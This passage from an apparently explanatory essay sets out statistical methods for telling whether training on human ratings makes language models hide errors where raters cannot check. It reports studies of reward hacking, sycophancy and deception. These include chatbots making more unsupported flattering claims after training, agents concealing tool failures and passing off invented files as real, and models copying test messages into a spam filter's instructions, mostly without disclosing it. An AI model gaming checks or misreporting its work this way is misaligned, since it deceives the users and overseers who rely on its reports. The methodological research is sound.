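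Suppose two runs with the same tool happen to end with error rates of 20% and 30%. The tool can't explain the gap, but if experts check 1,000 parts from each run and treat the parts as the sample, the gap is about five times its standard error and looks like overwhelming evidence of an effect.

The standard error of a group's average error rate depends on both sources of variation:

SE = √[(*s*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) / *R*]

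Here *R* is the number of runs per group, *n* is the number of parts checked per run, *p* is the error rate, and *s* is the standard deviation of the true error rate across runs. For illustration, *p* is 20% and *s* is 5 percentage points.

| Runs per group | Parts checked per run | Parts checked per group | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 300 | 3.7 points |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3,000 | 3.0 points |
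| 12 | 100 | 1,200 | 1.8 points |

With three runs, the error in the estimate can't fall below 2.9 points no matter how many parts the experts check. Twelve runs with 100 parts each give a better estimate than three runs with 1,000 parts each, and the experts check less than half as many parts.

Zhang treats the seed as the unit of inference for this reason, but points out that with five pairs of runs, an exact test on the pairs cannot give a *p*-value below 0.031, even if the same side wins every time. Very large effects need fewer runs. Egashira and colleagues repeated their main experiments with three seeds, and the "python" fault led to collapse each time.

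In the experiment with tools, every run also needs its own raters. If all the runs in a group learned from the same ten people, one unusually careful rater would affect them all, and the experimenter might mistake that rater's care for an effect of the tool. With six runs per tool and ten raters per run, the experiment needs 18 policies and 180 raters. If experts check 100 reports per policy and spend an hour on each report, they need 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

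A cheaper first step would be to use AI raters, as *RLHS* did, and give each group a different tool. The experimenter could then afford many more runs to test whether a policy's errors change with its raters' tools. But AI raters and people can miss different errors, so the experimenter would still need some runs with human raters to check whether the policies respond to them in the same way.

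## Which statistical test, and on which scale?

The experiments described so far all produce a table of error counts. A developer then has to decide whether the differences are larger than chance would produce, and which interpretation they support. The answer depends on the test and on whether the developer compares error rates by subtracting them, dividing them or converting them to odds.

### A regression for errors

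*Logistic regression* estimates how several factors at once affect the log-odds of an event. Here the event is an error in one part of an output:

log-odds of an error = *a* + *bT* + *cH* + *dD* + *g*(*T* × *H*) + *k*(*T* × *D*) + item effect + run effect

*T* is 1 for the model trained on ratings and 0 for the reference model. *H* is 1 if raters can't check the part and 0 if they can. *D* is the part's difficulty, which the developer can estimate from the reference model's failure rate over many separate attempts. The item effect allows some tasks to be harder than others for every model, and the run effect allows for habits that one training run picked up by chance. The regression estimates the remaining letters from the data.

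Leaving difficulty aside, training changes the log-odds of an error by *b* in checkable parts and by *b* + *g* in uncheckable ones. The difference, *g*, is the training-by-verifiability *interaction*.

The removal formula lowers the log-odds of an error by *βv*, so it fits this model exactly. With *β* = 3 and verifiabilities of 0.9 and 0.05, *b* is −2.7, *b* + *g* is −0.15, and *g* is 2.55. A developer who has a verifiability score for every part can use *v* instead of *H*. The coefficient of *T* × *v* then estimates −*β*, and *b* becomes the change in the log-odds of an error in parts where raters never catch one. Under removal, this *b* should be about zero, while under placement it should be positive.

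The regression needs the *T* × *D* term because, under the difficulty reading, training fixes easy work faster than hard work. In the earlier example of matching by failure rate, errors fell from 46 to 17 in the checkable parts and from 94 to 73 in the uncheckable ones, entirely because more of the uncheckable parts were hard. Without difficulty terms, the regression gives *g* = 0.73, which is just large enough to be mistaken for a real effect. Adding *D* alone leaves *g* at about 0.8. *g* falls to zero, the correct value, only when the regression also includes *T* × *D*.

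### Two tests on the 400 parts

The *interaction test* assesses whether *g* differs from zero, that is, whether training changed errors differently in the two groups. The *hidden-error test* assesses whether *b* + *g* is above zero, that is, whether errors became more common in the parts raters can't check.

In the 400-part example, the reference model makes 40 errors in each group of 200, so the odds of an error are 40/160 = 0.25. If training leaves 10 checkable errors, the odds there fall to 10/190, or 0.053, and the log-odds fall by 1.56. If it leaves 40 uncheckable errors, the log-odds there do not change, so *g* is 1.56. The standard error of *g* is the square root of the sum of 1/count over all eight counts (errors and correct parts in each cell), or 0.45. *z* is *g* divided by its standard error, and luck alone produces a *z* beyond 1.96 in either direction 5% of the time.

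| | 10 checkable and 40 uncheckable errors | 10 checkable and 70 uncheckable errors |
|---|---|---|
| Change in log-odds, checkable parts | −1.56 | −1.56 |
| Change in log-odds, uncheckable parts | 0 | +0.77 |
| Interaction *g* | 1.56 | 2.33 |
| *z* for the interaction test | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| *z* for the hidden-error test | 0 | 3.3 |

The interaction test is clearly positive in both columns, although training added no hidden errors in the first and 30 in the second. Only the hidden-error test distinguishes training that added hidden errors from training that only removed errors raters could check. Even if that test is positive, someone has to examine the errors to tell whether the model placed them where raters couldn't check or just took less care there.

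The interaction test can also be positive when no rater was involved. In the earlier example of training on a perfect answer key, errors fell from 30 to 5 in 100 easy parts and from 60 to 50 in 100 hard ones, which gives an interaction *z* of 2.9. To rule out this kind of result, a developer can compare with a truth-trained model. The hidden-error test, however, needs the model before training as its reference, because it measures whether training added errors.

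A *z* of zero on the hidden-error test doesn't prove that training added nothing. With 40 errors in 200 parts both before and after training, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.61 to 1.63. If the true rate before training was 20%, the rate afterwards could plausibly be from 13% to 29%. A developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 20% to 25% needs experts to check, for each model, about 1,100 parts that raters can't check.

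### The same claims on three scales

The marketplace experiment in *Machine Bullshit* shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In each of 1,200 shopping scenarios, Liang and colleagues varied whether the chatbot's information about the cheapest product listed the feature the customer wanted as present, absent or unspecified. An AI judge then classified what the chatbot said about that feature. The figures below count Llama-3-8b's statements that the product had the feature when the chatbot's information did not support this.

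| | Feature unspecified | Feature known to be absent |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims before training | 20.9% | 11.8% |
| Unsupported claims after training | 84.5% | 67.9% |
| Rise in percentage points | 63.6 | 56.1 |
| Odds ratio (odds after ÷ odds before) | 20.6 | 15.8 |
| Risk ratio (rate after ÷ rate before) | 4.0 | 5.8 |

Measured in percentage points or odds, training had a larger effect when the feature was unspecified than when the chatbot had information that it was absent, but the risk ratio reverses that order. A second model, Llama-2-7b, shows the same reversal, with an odds ratio of 13.2 in the first case and 10.5 in the second, but risk ratios of 3.5 and 3.8.

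*Disagreement Concerning Effect-Measure Modification* (2021), a paper on this problem in epidemiology, explains that the risk ratio can reverse which effect looks larger when one counts the opposite outcome, while the odds ratio and the difference in percentage points each give the same answer whichever outcome is counted. The share of answers without an unsupported claim fell from 79.1% to 15.5% when the feature was unspecified, and from 88.2% to 32.1% when it was absent. After training, that share was a fifth of its original value in the first case and more than a third in the second, so by this ratio the effect is again larger on unspecified features.

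Liang and colleagues used the odds scale. They concluded that training amplified deception more when the chatbot lacked the information, and supported this with a *Breslow–Day test*, which checks whether two or more tables could share one odds ratio. The test estimates a common odds ratio, which here lies between 15.8 and 20.6, and calculates how many unsupported claims each table would contain if that ratio held and the table's totals stayed the same. For each table, it squares the gap between the actual and expected numbers and divides by the variance, then adds up the results. If two tables shared one odds ratio, this sum would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, and Liang and colleagues report 15.34.

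That figure matches a calculation with 6,000 answers in each cell, which is 1,200 scenarios answered in five evaluation rounds. If each scenario counts once, the total is about 3, which would not be significant. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) points out that several answers to the same question are not independent draws. How much the repeated rounds should count depends on how alike the five answers to a scenario were. The rise in unsupported claims, from 20.9% to 84.5%, is large enough to be significant under either count.

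This interaction is not skew, because "unspecified" describes what the chatbot knew, not what the customer could check. Customers saw only the prices in every version, so they could not check a claim about the feature whether the chatbot was guessing or contradicting its own information. To measure skew in the same shop, an experimenter could compare false claims about features with false claims about prices, which customers can check.

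### Choosing a scale

Psychologists have argued for decades about how the choice of scale affects interactions. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, call an interaction *removable* if it disappears when one stretches or compresses the measurement scale without changing the order of the values. (This is unrelated to the removal reading.) Only interactions that cross over, such as one group's errors rising while the other's fall, remain under every such change. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, warn that this matters especially for yes-or-no outcomes and for scales with a floor or ceiling, and an error rate has both a floor and a ceiling.

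An outcome of 10 checkable and 70 uncheckable errors is a crossover, so no order-preserving scale can remove the difference. The same is true of 10 and 40, because both groups began at 20%, and any such scale will give them equal values at the start and unequal values at the end. Matching parts by the reference model's failure rate therefore removes both the scale problem and the difficulty confound, provided that the true rates match and not just the observed ones.

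When the groups start at different rates, an interaction is nearly guaranteed on some scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*, a guide for medical researchers, notes that if two factors both affect an outcome, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one scale. Economists face the same problem when they compare changes in two groups over time. *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?* (2020) observes that two groups may move in parallel in logarithms but not in the original units.

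Log-odds have a theoretical advantage for studying training, since training on a reward multiplies the odds of each behaviour. Shapira and colleagues show that the resulting change in percentage points also depends on *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the behaviour's initial frequency. If training triples the odds of two kinds of error, one that began at 50% rises to 75%, and one that began at 5% rises to about 14%. A developer who measured in percentage points would report very different effects, even though the log-odds of both rose by the same amount.

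The share of errors that are hidden, the simplest measure of skew, can mislead in the same way. Suppose the reference model gets 10% of one group of 200 parts wrong and 40% of another group of 200, and raters check both groups equally well. If training multiplies the odds of an error by 0.375 in both groups, errors fall from 20 to 8 in the first and from 80 to 40 in the second. The second group's share of all errors rises slightly, from 80% to 83%, only because the groups started with different error rates.

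Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, use log-odds to study sycophancy, by which they mean dropping a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. They separate how strongly a model favors its answer from how far a suggestion shifts it. If a model gives its own answer a probability of 60% and the suggested one 30%, its lead is 0.69 in log-odds. With 90% and 3%, the lead is 3.4. A suggestion that reduces the lead by 1 changes the first model's answer but not the second's. A trained model that changes its answers less often than its base model may therefore be just as easily swayed but start with a larger lead. Yao and colleagues compare suggestions only among questions with similar leads, which is another form of matching.

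Harm to users is better measured by the difference in error rates than by log-odds, because it depends on how many wrong answers they act on. *Anterior Modifiers in the Emergence of Neurodevelopmental Disorders (AMEND)*, a review in child psychiatry, makes the same distinction, preferring differences in rates for public health and a multiplicative scale for studying how a disorder develops in stages. Few researchers report both scales. *Inappropriate Evaluation of Effect Modifications Based on Categorical Outcomes*, a review of medical trials, found that over 80% of the trials reported differences between subgroups on a relative scale only.

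*On Modeling and Estimation for the Relative Risk and Risk Difference* (2015), a statistics paper, describes another peculiarity of log-odds, called *non-collapsibility*. Suppose half the parts are easy, with a 10% error rate, and half are hard, with a 90% error rate. If training cuts the odds of an error to a quarter of their previous value in both groups, the rates fall to 2.7% and 69%. The overall rate falls from 50% to 36%, so the overall odds ratio is 0.56 instead of 0.25, even though difficulty isn't confounded with anything. A developer who adds an item effect and sees *g* change therefore can't conclude that difficulty was responsible. It is safer to compare the error rates that each version of the regression predicts for the same set of parts.

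Whatever the scale, the developer should publish the raw counts, so that readers can work out the others for themselves.

### The direction of the errors

When the chatbot's information did not specify whether a product had a feature, the chatbot could wrongly claim either that the product had the feature or that it didn't.

| Llama-3-8b on an unspecified feature | Before training | After training |
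|---|---|---|
| Claims the product has it | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Claims the product lacks it | 16.8% | 5.8% |
| Makes no definite claim | 62.3% | 9.7% |

Before training, the chatbot was about 1.2 times as likely to make the claim customers would like as the one they wouldn't, and after training it was 14.6 times as likely. The change has a *z* of about 16, even if each scenario counts only once.

Unwelcome unsupported claims fell by two-thirds after training, while welcome ones quadrupled. If training had merely made the chatbot bolder or more careless, both kinds should have become more common. A preference among the raters easily explains the difference, but neglect doesn't. Shapira and colleagues found that a behaviour spreads when it goes together with high reward, so the kind of claim that raters reward should become more common. The one-sided arithmetic checker that Egashira and colleagues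 tested seems to have had a similar effect.

The errors of a chatbot trained to be truthful could also favor one answer. If most dishwashers have adjustable racks, "yes" is the best guess when the information is missing. An experimenter can prevent this by making the feature present in exactly half of the products. In the marketplace data, the claim customers would welcome also became much more common when the chatbot knew it was false, which guesses about typical products can't explain. The same tendency raised correct claims from 87.5% to 97.8% on products that did have the feature, so a developer who tested only those products would have seen an improvement.

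The developer should state which direction they expect the errors to lean before looking at the data. For example, in a model's reports on its own work, they could count the failed checks reported as passed and the passed checks reported as failed. Carelessness should produce some of both, while training on approval should produce more of the first than the second. The test doesn't work for invented citations, which have no opposite error, or for subtle errors that are no more flattering than obvious ones.

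### Errors across checkpoints

Comparing only the first and last versions of a model can hide changes during training. Suppose the 200 uncheckable parts contain 40 errors at the start, 25 after a quarter of the training, 30 at the halfway point and 40 at the end. The hidden-error test finds no change, even though the model improved and then got worse, perhaps because it had learned to win approval without being right. To detect this, experts would have to check saved versions from several points in training.

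The developer can replace *T* in the regression with the number of training steps and test whether hidden errors rise with it. A straight line would fit the example badly, so plotting the counts first or allowing for a bend is better. Looking at the counts and then choosing the checkpoint with the lowest one as the starting point would exaggerate the rise, because that count is probably low partly by luck.

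Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, guard against an arbitrary choice of threshold. They studied planted biases, of which policies exploited six and never found two. At each step, they measured how far the biased judge's reward exceeded the same judge's reward without the bias, and how many of the high-scoring answers used the planted shortcut. They fixed 12 pairs of thresholds in advance and recorded when both measures first passed each pair. They used the most common step as the official start of exploitation and reported the earliest and latest as a range. For one bias, the range ran from step 301 to step 443, so an observer using a single pair of thresholds could have been off by 142 steps.

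An odds ratio from the first 60 steps, comparing how often the shortcut appeared in successful and failed answers, also partly predicted when exploitation would begin. Exploitation began at step 478 when the ratio was 0.53 and at step 68 when it was 1.02. A shortcut that accompanies good work spreads along with it, so hidden errors might appear earliest where they accompany real improvements.

Saved versions of a model also show which stage of training is responsible. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of programming tasks, measured cheating in three models before any extra training, after fine-tuning on examples, and after reinforcement learning. Cheating rose at both stages, and in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct it went from 3% at the start to 38% at the end. A developer who compared only the first and last versions might attribute the whole increase to the reward, even though the model learned some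 of the cheating from examples.

Yao and colleagues tested 13 versions of open models from five families, using only multiple-choice questions, and found that two similar-looking behaviours had different origins. Every base model was already swayed by a claim placed in the question, and more so when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable source. The base models rarely dropped an answer just because the user objected, but every later version did so more often than its base.

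*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study of models that handle images, recommends another measure for monitoring training. The measure is the share of outputs that a trusted judge rejects, among those that earn more reward than the fine-tuned model's did. If that share is higher than among all outputs, the gains come disproportionately from bad work. But removing visible errors can produce the same warning, because a long report that loses them and keeps one hidden error earns more reward, and the trusted judge still rejects it.

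### Clustered parts, training runs and multiple tests

The *z* values above assume that the parts are independent, but parts of the same report usually aren't, because one misunderstanding can spoil several steps. In Miller's example from DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the standard error was 1.34 after allowing for the grouping and 0.44 without it.

If each group contains *m* parts, and errors within a group have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the error rate grows by a factor of 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*. Suppose the 200 uncheckable parts come from 20 reports with 10 such parts each, and *ρ* is 0.2. The factor is then 2.8, so the standard error grows by about two-thirds, and the *z* on the hidden-error test falls from 3.3 to 2.0, which is barely significant. Having both models do the same tasks helps offset this, because one can then compare them report by report.

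The regression therefore needs an effect for each report and another for each part within it. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compares six models on 1,497 questions. When the regression included an effect for each subject but none for each question, the standard error of the difference between two models was 0.0157. Adding the question effect reduced it to 0.0130, because the regression could then account for all six models having answered the same questions.

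An effect for each training run allows some runs to make more errors overall, but it does not allow the skew to differ between runs. For that, the regression also needs a separate *g* for each run, known as a *random slope*. Without it, the regression treats the parts, rather than the training runs, as the sample.

Results can differ a lot between training runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a study of repeated fine-tuning, found that the same model trained on the same data could get a harmfulness score of 0.73 or 0.82, depending on the random seed. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), an experiment with a 35-billion-parameter model, three runs that differed only in the seed had a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The best and worst of these runs differed by more than the effect of any change the researchers made on purpose. They estimated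 that detecting their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per group, and that detecting an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Three runs are too few even to measure the spread well, and the 95% interval for that standard deviation ran from 2.3 to 27.7 points. Most researchers don't have the resources for so many runs. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), for example, bases most of its results on a single model, because retraining a model takes much more computation than testing it again.

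Developers who run many tests will also find effects that aren't there. Testing five kinds of part at four checkpoints on three scales gives 60 results, of which about three will be significant by chance. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models and compared every pair. In 19% of the simulations, at least one pair seemed to differ. A *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, reduced this to 4%. The less strict *Holm* method compares the smallest *p*-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on until one fails. Among the six real models, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction and three afterwards. For skew, the simplest protection is to choose one scale, one final checkpoint and the two main tests before training begins, and to label everything else exploratory.

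### Mislabelled parts and faulty answer keys

Both tests assume that the developer knows which parts raters can check. Suppose 20% of the labels in each group are wrong, at random.

| Outcome after training | Test | *z* with correct labels | *z* with 20% of labels wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 checkable and 40 uncheckable errors | Interaction | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| 10 checkable and 70 uncheckable errors | Interaction | 5.3 | 3.2 |
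| 10 checkable and 70 uncheckable errors | Hidden-error | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Random labelling mistakes mix the two groups and make them look more alike, so a real effect may go unnoticed. In the first row, the parts labelled uncheckable would seem to improve from 40 errors to 34, even though the truly uncheckable parts hadn't improved. Mistakes that depend on the trained model's own errors can instead create a false effect, as in the circular labelling described earlier.

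The answer key is a more serious problem, because whoever supplies the correct verdicts may also do worse on the parts that raters can't check. *Checking the Checkers* describes a verifier without access to reference answers that wrongly rejected 49.0% of correct answers in the hardest quarter of problems but only 0.6% in the easiest. Suppose a developer used this verifier as the answer key, and the uncheckable parts were as hard for it as that hardest quarter. Suppose also that the verifier caught every real error, and that training cut the true error rate from 20% to 5% in both the checkable and uncheckable parts.

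| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| True errors in 200 checkable parts | 40 | 10 |
| True errors in 200 uncheckable parts | 40 | 10 |
| Errors marked in the checkable parts | 41 | 11 |
| Errors marked in the uncheckable parts | 118 | 103 |

Training improved both groups equally. The hidden share of errors appears to rise from 74% to 90%, with a *z* of 2.9 for the interaction, only because the verifier counted some correct work as errors.

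If the developer knows how often the key catches real errors (*c*) and how often it rejects correct parts (*f*), they can correct for this:

true error rate = (marked error rate − *f*) / (*c* − *f*)

For the uncheckable parts after training, this gives (0.5155 − 0.49) / (1 − 0.49) = 0.05, which is correct. But because *c* − *f* is only about a half, the correction also roughly doubles the standard error.

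An answer key made by experts can also miss an increase in errors that raters cannot check. Suppose training raises the true number of these errors from 40 to 70 and makes them subtler, so that experts catch 90% of them before training and 50% afterwards. The experts would then count 36 errors before and 35 after, and the hidden-error test would find no increase. Planting the same errors in both models' work and measuring how many the experts catch would show whether the trained model's writing had become harder to check in general, but not whether its own errors had become subtler. To detect subtler errors, the developer needs evidence that doesn't depend on reading the output, such as running the code on many more inputs or looking up the fact at its source.

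## What is left of the test when raters can check very little?

The interaction test compares errors in parts that raters can check with errors in parts that they can't, so it needs a fair number of both kinds of part. Some work has hardly any checkable parts. A rater who reads a long argument in advanced physics may be able to check little besides the arithmetic, and someone who gives an AI agent a day's programming often sees only its final message. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects that checking code may increasingly replace writing it as the bottleneck in software work.

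Suppose raters can check only 20 of the 1,000 parts in a model's outputs. The reference model gets 20% of the checkable parts and 20% of the uncheckable parts wrong. As in the 400-part example, training cuts the error rate to 5% in the checkable parts and leaves it unchanged in the rest.

| | 200 checkable and 200 uncheckable parts | 20 checkable and 980 uncheckable parts |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in checkable parts | 40 → 10 | 4 → 1 |
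| Errors in uncheckable parts | 40 → 40 | 196 → 196 |
| Hidden share of errors | 50% → 80% | 98% → 99.5% |
| Skew | 30 points | 1.5 points |
| Interaction *g* | 1.56 | 1.56 |
| Standard error of *g* | 0.45 | 1.17 |
| *z* | 3.5 | 1.3 |

The effect is the same size in both columns, but the standard error depends mostly on the smallest counts, one of which is now a single error. Even with a million uncheckable parts, *z* would still be 1.3. If training eliminated all four checkable errors, an exact test on the 20 checkable parts would still give a *p*-value of about 0.11, so no improvement could reach the usual 5% threshold. The skew also can't exceed 2 points, because 98% of the reference model's errors are already hidden.

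A developer could collect more output. For an 80% chance of detecting this effect, experts would have to examine about 90 checkable parts from each model. If one part in 50 is checkable, each model would have to produce about 4,500 parts. But the few parts that raters can check may be a poor comparison for the rest. If they are all dates and sums, they differ from the reasoning around them in kind as well as in verifiability, and the developer may not find checkable parts that are as difficult as the uncheckable ones.

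The hidden-error test still works in principle, because it uses only the uncheckable parts. If hidden errors rise, the developer can suspect neglect or placement. If they stay level, removal, difficulty, or training that had no effect could explain the result, and there is no checkable group to help choose between them. The test also depends entirely on whoever supplies the correct verdicts.

### When the answer key weakens too

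Work that raters can't check is often hard for anyone to mark. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists re-examine six benchmarks on which leading models had scored badly. On four of these, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 502 questions, and the original graders rejected 250 of its answers. The physicists sorted the rejections into model errors, where the question and reference answer were sound and the model was wrong; grader errors, where the grader rejected a correct answer; and benchmark errors, where the question or reference answer was faulty.

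| Benchmark | Rejected answers | Model errors | Grader errors | Benchmark errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLE-Physics | 98 | 8 | 4 | 86 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 0 | 48 | 26 |
| PHYBench | 56 | 3 | 40 | 13 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 1 | 3 | 18 |
| Total | 250 | 12 | 95 | 143 |

In one PHYBench question, the model gave the tension in a rope as *P*/(3√6), and the grader gave it no credit because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal. A developer who used these graders as the answer key would have counted 250 errors, but the physicists blamed the model for 12 of them.

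Those 12 understate how often the model is wrong. On HLE-Physics and PHYBench, the model got up to five attempts at each question, and a question left the audit once the grader accepted one, so the audit missed mistakes that the model made only sometimes. When Ansari and colleagues retested GPT-5.6 Sol on the 116 HLE-Physics questions that survived the audit, about one attempt in five was still wrong. They also report 19 model errors among 308 across all six benchmarks, but on the other two benchmarks the physicists reviewed every selected question, whatever the model had answered, and could not count grader errors.

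The audit has a more serious gap for anyone interested in skew. A grader is likely to accept a hidden error, but the physicists looked only at rejected answers in the four main runs. They could therefore find answers that were wrongly rejected, but not ones that were wrongly accepted.

Experts also disagree about hard questions. Two reviewers labeled 196 of the 250 rejections and disagreed on 56 of them (29%), which a third reviewer then decided. In 22 of these disputes, only one of the two reviewers blamed the model, which is more than the number of errors finally attributed to it. The reviewers were PhD students who could see a preliminary review written by an AI, which may have made them agree more often.

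Developers often use a second model as the checker because experts are expensive, but a checker may catch fewer errors when the model it checks is stronger. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 14 open models and GPT-4o solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. *Checking the Checkers* reports this difference between two models as a decline that happened as the checked model got stronger, though it acknowledges that nobody has directly measured such a decline during reinforcement learning. Both Qwen models come from the same developer, so shared blind spots may explain some of the difference, but Zhou and colleagues saw the same pattern with nearly all their checkers.

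The proposed explanation is that weak models contradict themselves, whereas strong models carry an early mistake consistently to the end. Obvious slips did become less frequent as the models became more capable. None of the models had been trained against these particular checkers, which suggests that greater ability can make errors harder to catch even when a model hasn't learned to exploit its checkers. The models' earlier training on ratings may have contributed, however.

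A developer who used such a checker as the answer key could be badly misled. Suppose training takes a model from the level of Llama-3.1-8B to that of Qwen3-32B, but the model makes 40 errors in 200 parts both before and after. The checker would find about 27 errors before training and 7 afterwards, so errors would seem to have fallen by three-quarters when their number had not changed.

One result from Zhou and colleagues counts against the idea that hard work is simply hard to check. The rate at which checkers caught wrong solutions showed no clear trend with problem difficulty. But checkers rejected more correct solutions on harder problems, and in 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the checker had made its own mistake while working out the answer. In the earlier example of a faulty answer key, rejections of this kind made the hidden share of errors seem to rise.

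On hard mathematics problems, stronger checkers helped only up to a point, with balanced accuracy levelling off at around 65%. Asking a model to check its own answers is worse. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), six models judged the same wrong answers to medical image questions without knowing which model had written each one, and they were more likely to accept their own. A panel of models may not add much either. *Checking the Checkers* cites a finding that nine leading AI judges made such similar mistakes that they were worth about two independent votes.

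### Agents that report on their own work

Users who see only an agent's final report can't check any of the steps behind it. Greenblatt's examples of skipped work were mostly of this kind. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, got round the problem by breaking the agents' tools themselves, so that they knew what an honest report would have to admit. They speak of *upward deception* when

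Φ(report, goal) > Φ(steps, goal)

where Φ is 1 if the task looks successful and 0 if it looks failed. In other words, the report describes a success and the record of the agent's steps shows a failure. The definition doesn't require any intention to deceive.

They gave 200 tasks of five types to agents built on 11 models.

| Obstacle | What they counted | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
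| The tool for reading files is broken | Failure not reported | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file doesn't contain the answer | Problem not reported | 76.4% | 55–90% |
| The right file won't open, but a similar one will | Answer taken from the wrong file, without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no tool for downloading a file | Failure not reported | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| | Invented file passed off as the real one | 22.3% | 5–42.5% |
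| The file to be downloaded doesn't exist | Failure not reported | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |
| | Invented file passed off as the real one | 45.0% | 0–70% |

GPT-5 passed off invented files as real in 5% of the tasks without a download tool and in none of the tasks where the file didn't exist. It often invented files but labelled them as synthetic, which Guo and colleagues counted as honest. GPT-5 also judged the whole experiment.

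As with Greenblatt's examples, the difficulty of the work doesn't explain these reports well, but the instructions explain some of them. Many tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one choice from a list, which left little room to mention a problem. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, unreported failures fell by 22.5 to 40 points. An explicit instruction to report problems and not to guess cut misreporting by 33 to 48 points, though 25–50% of cases remained. Guo and colleagues suggest that training rewards answers that look complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor glitch. They didn't compare any model with an earlier version of itself, so the experiment can't show that ratings taught the models to misreport.

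Tool failures are less common in ordinary use than in an experiment designed around them. Rogero describes a study in which Transluce, a research organisation, looked for misreporting in real coding sessions. Claude Opus 5 graded 8,600 session records using a written rubric, and GPT-5.6 Sol then argued against each of its most serious verdicts. In the public dataset that supplied some of the records, 1.8% of sessions contained severe *overselling*, meaning the agent gave a false or inflated account of its work, blatantly or with serious consequences. The rubric counted a claim only if the agent could easily have told the truth from its own logs, which excludes most honest mistakes on hard work.

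The true rate of skipped and unreported work is probably higher than 1.8%, which covers only the worst cases. The researchers also found omissions harder to spot than false statements, because checking for an omission means reading the entire record. The figures can't be used to compare a trained model with a reference, since different models worked on different tasks.

Another approach is to score the same output on two measures, only one of which the model can game. The gap between the two scores replaces the comparison between checkable and uncheckable parts. In a small trial of this approach, a developer asked four models to add about ten new example messages to the instructions of a spam filter. The request included the messages used to test the filter, and copying them into the instructions would raise the test score without improving the filter.

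| Model | Runs in which it copied test messages | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 | 0–16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 | 34–74% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 15 of 20 | 53–89% |

Gemini disclosed the copying in 2 of its 11 cases and Qwen in none of its 15. Each model had 20 runs on a single task, which is enough to separate the two models that copied from the two that didn't, but not to rank Gemini and Qwen. The developer never ran the filter on fresh messages, so the gap between the two scores has not been measured.

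### Ways to restore the contrast

An experimenter can replace the hardest work with tasks that experts can mark, and give raters less time, skill or information than the experts have. Wen and colleagues did this when they gave raters ten minutes per program and kept the full set of tests for themselves. The experimenter can then choose how many parts are checkable, train a truth-trained model for comparison, and run every test described so far. This can't establish whether the results hold for work that nobody can mark, and Zhou and colleagues give a reason to doubt that they do. GPT-4o was a more useful checker than the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B on problems of middling difficulty, but the two were about equally unhelpful on the hardest problems and on solutions by the strongest models. An effect of rater skill measured on moderately hard tasks may therefore shrink on harder ones.

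Planted errors, used earlier to measure verifiability and test the answer key, show how often raters catch errors but not how many errors the model made itself. The method requires some work that experts are sure is correct, and it takes many planted errors where raters miss almost everything. For example, to distinguish parts where raters catch 2% of errors from parts where they catch 5%, an experimenter needs about 580 planted errors in each kind of part.

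Sometimes later events show whether an output was right. A forecast comes true or doesn't, a program fails in use, or a customer discovers that a dishwasher lacks adjustable racks, as in *RLHS*. Nobody has to judge the text, so errors that are hard to spot there can still be found. But an outcome usually reflects the whole output. If a report has 50 parts and each has an independent 5% chance of being wrong, 92% of reports contain an error. If training halves the chance for each part, 72% still do, and the outcome doesn't show which part was wrong. Some errors never have a visible consequence, and people see only the results of advice they followed.

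In mathematics, a proof assistant such as Lean can check every step of a proof, including steps that could barely be checked before. But it confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so someone still has to judge whether that statement expresses the original problem. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of five collections of formal problems with 4,833 findings, including statements that were trivially true and others that nobody could prove. One system that translated answers into formal statements and then proved them had a precision of 84.5%, so about one in six of the answers it accepted was wrong. Formal proof therefore restores a contrast between the proof steps, which a computer can check, and the translation, which a person has to judge. If a policy exploits its checker, its errors should be concentrated in the translation. The method is little use for a medical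 report or a business plan, which has no formal statement to prove.

Random deep audits work for anything that experts can mark, however slowly. Experts choose parts at random, including parts that raters approved, and check them without a time limit. This gives an unbiased estimate of how common hidden errors are, provided the experts are reliable. For CMT-Benchmark, another of the six physics benchmarks, Ansari and colleagues asked reviewers to outline their own approach to a question before reading the reference solution. This is a sensible precaution against agreeing with an answer because it looks plausible.

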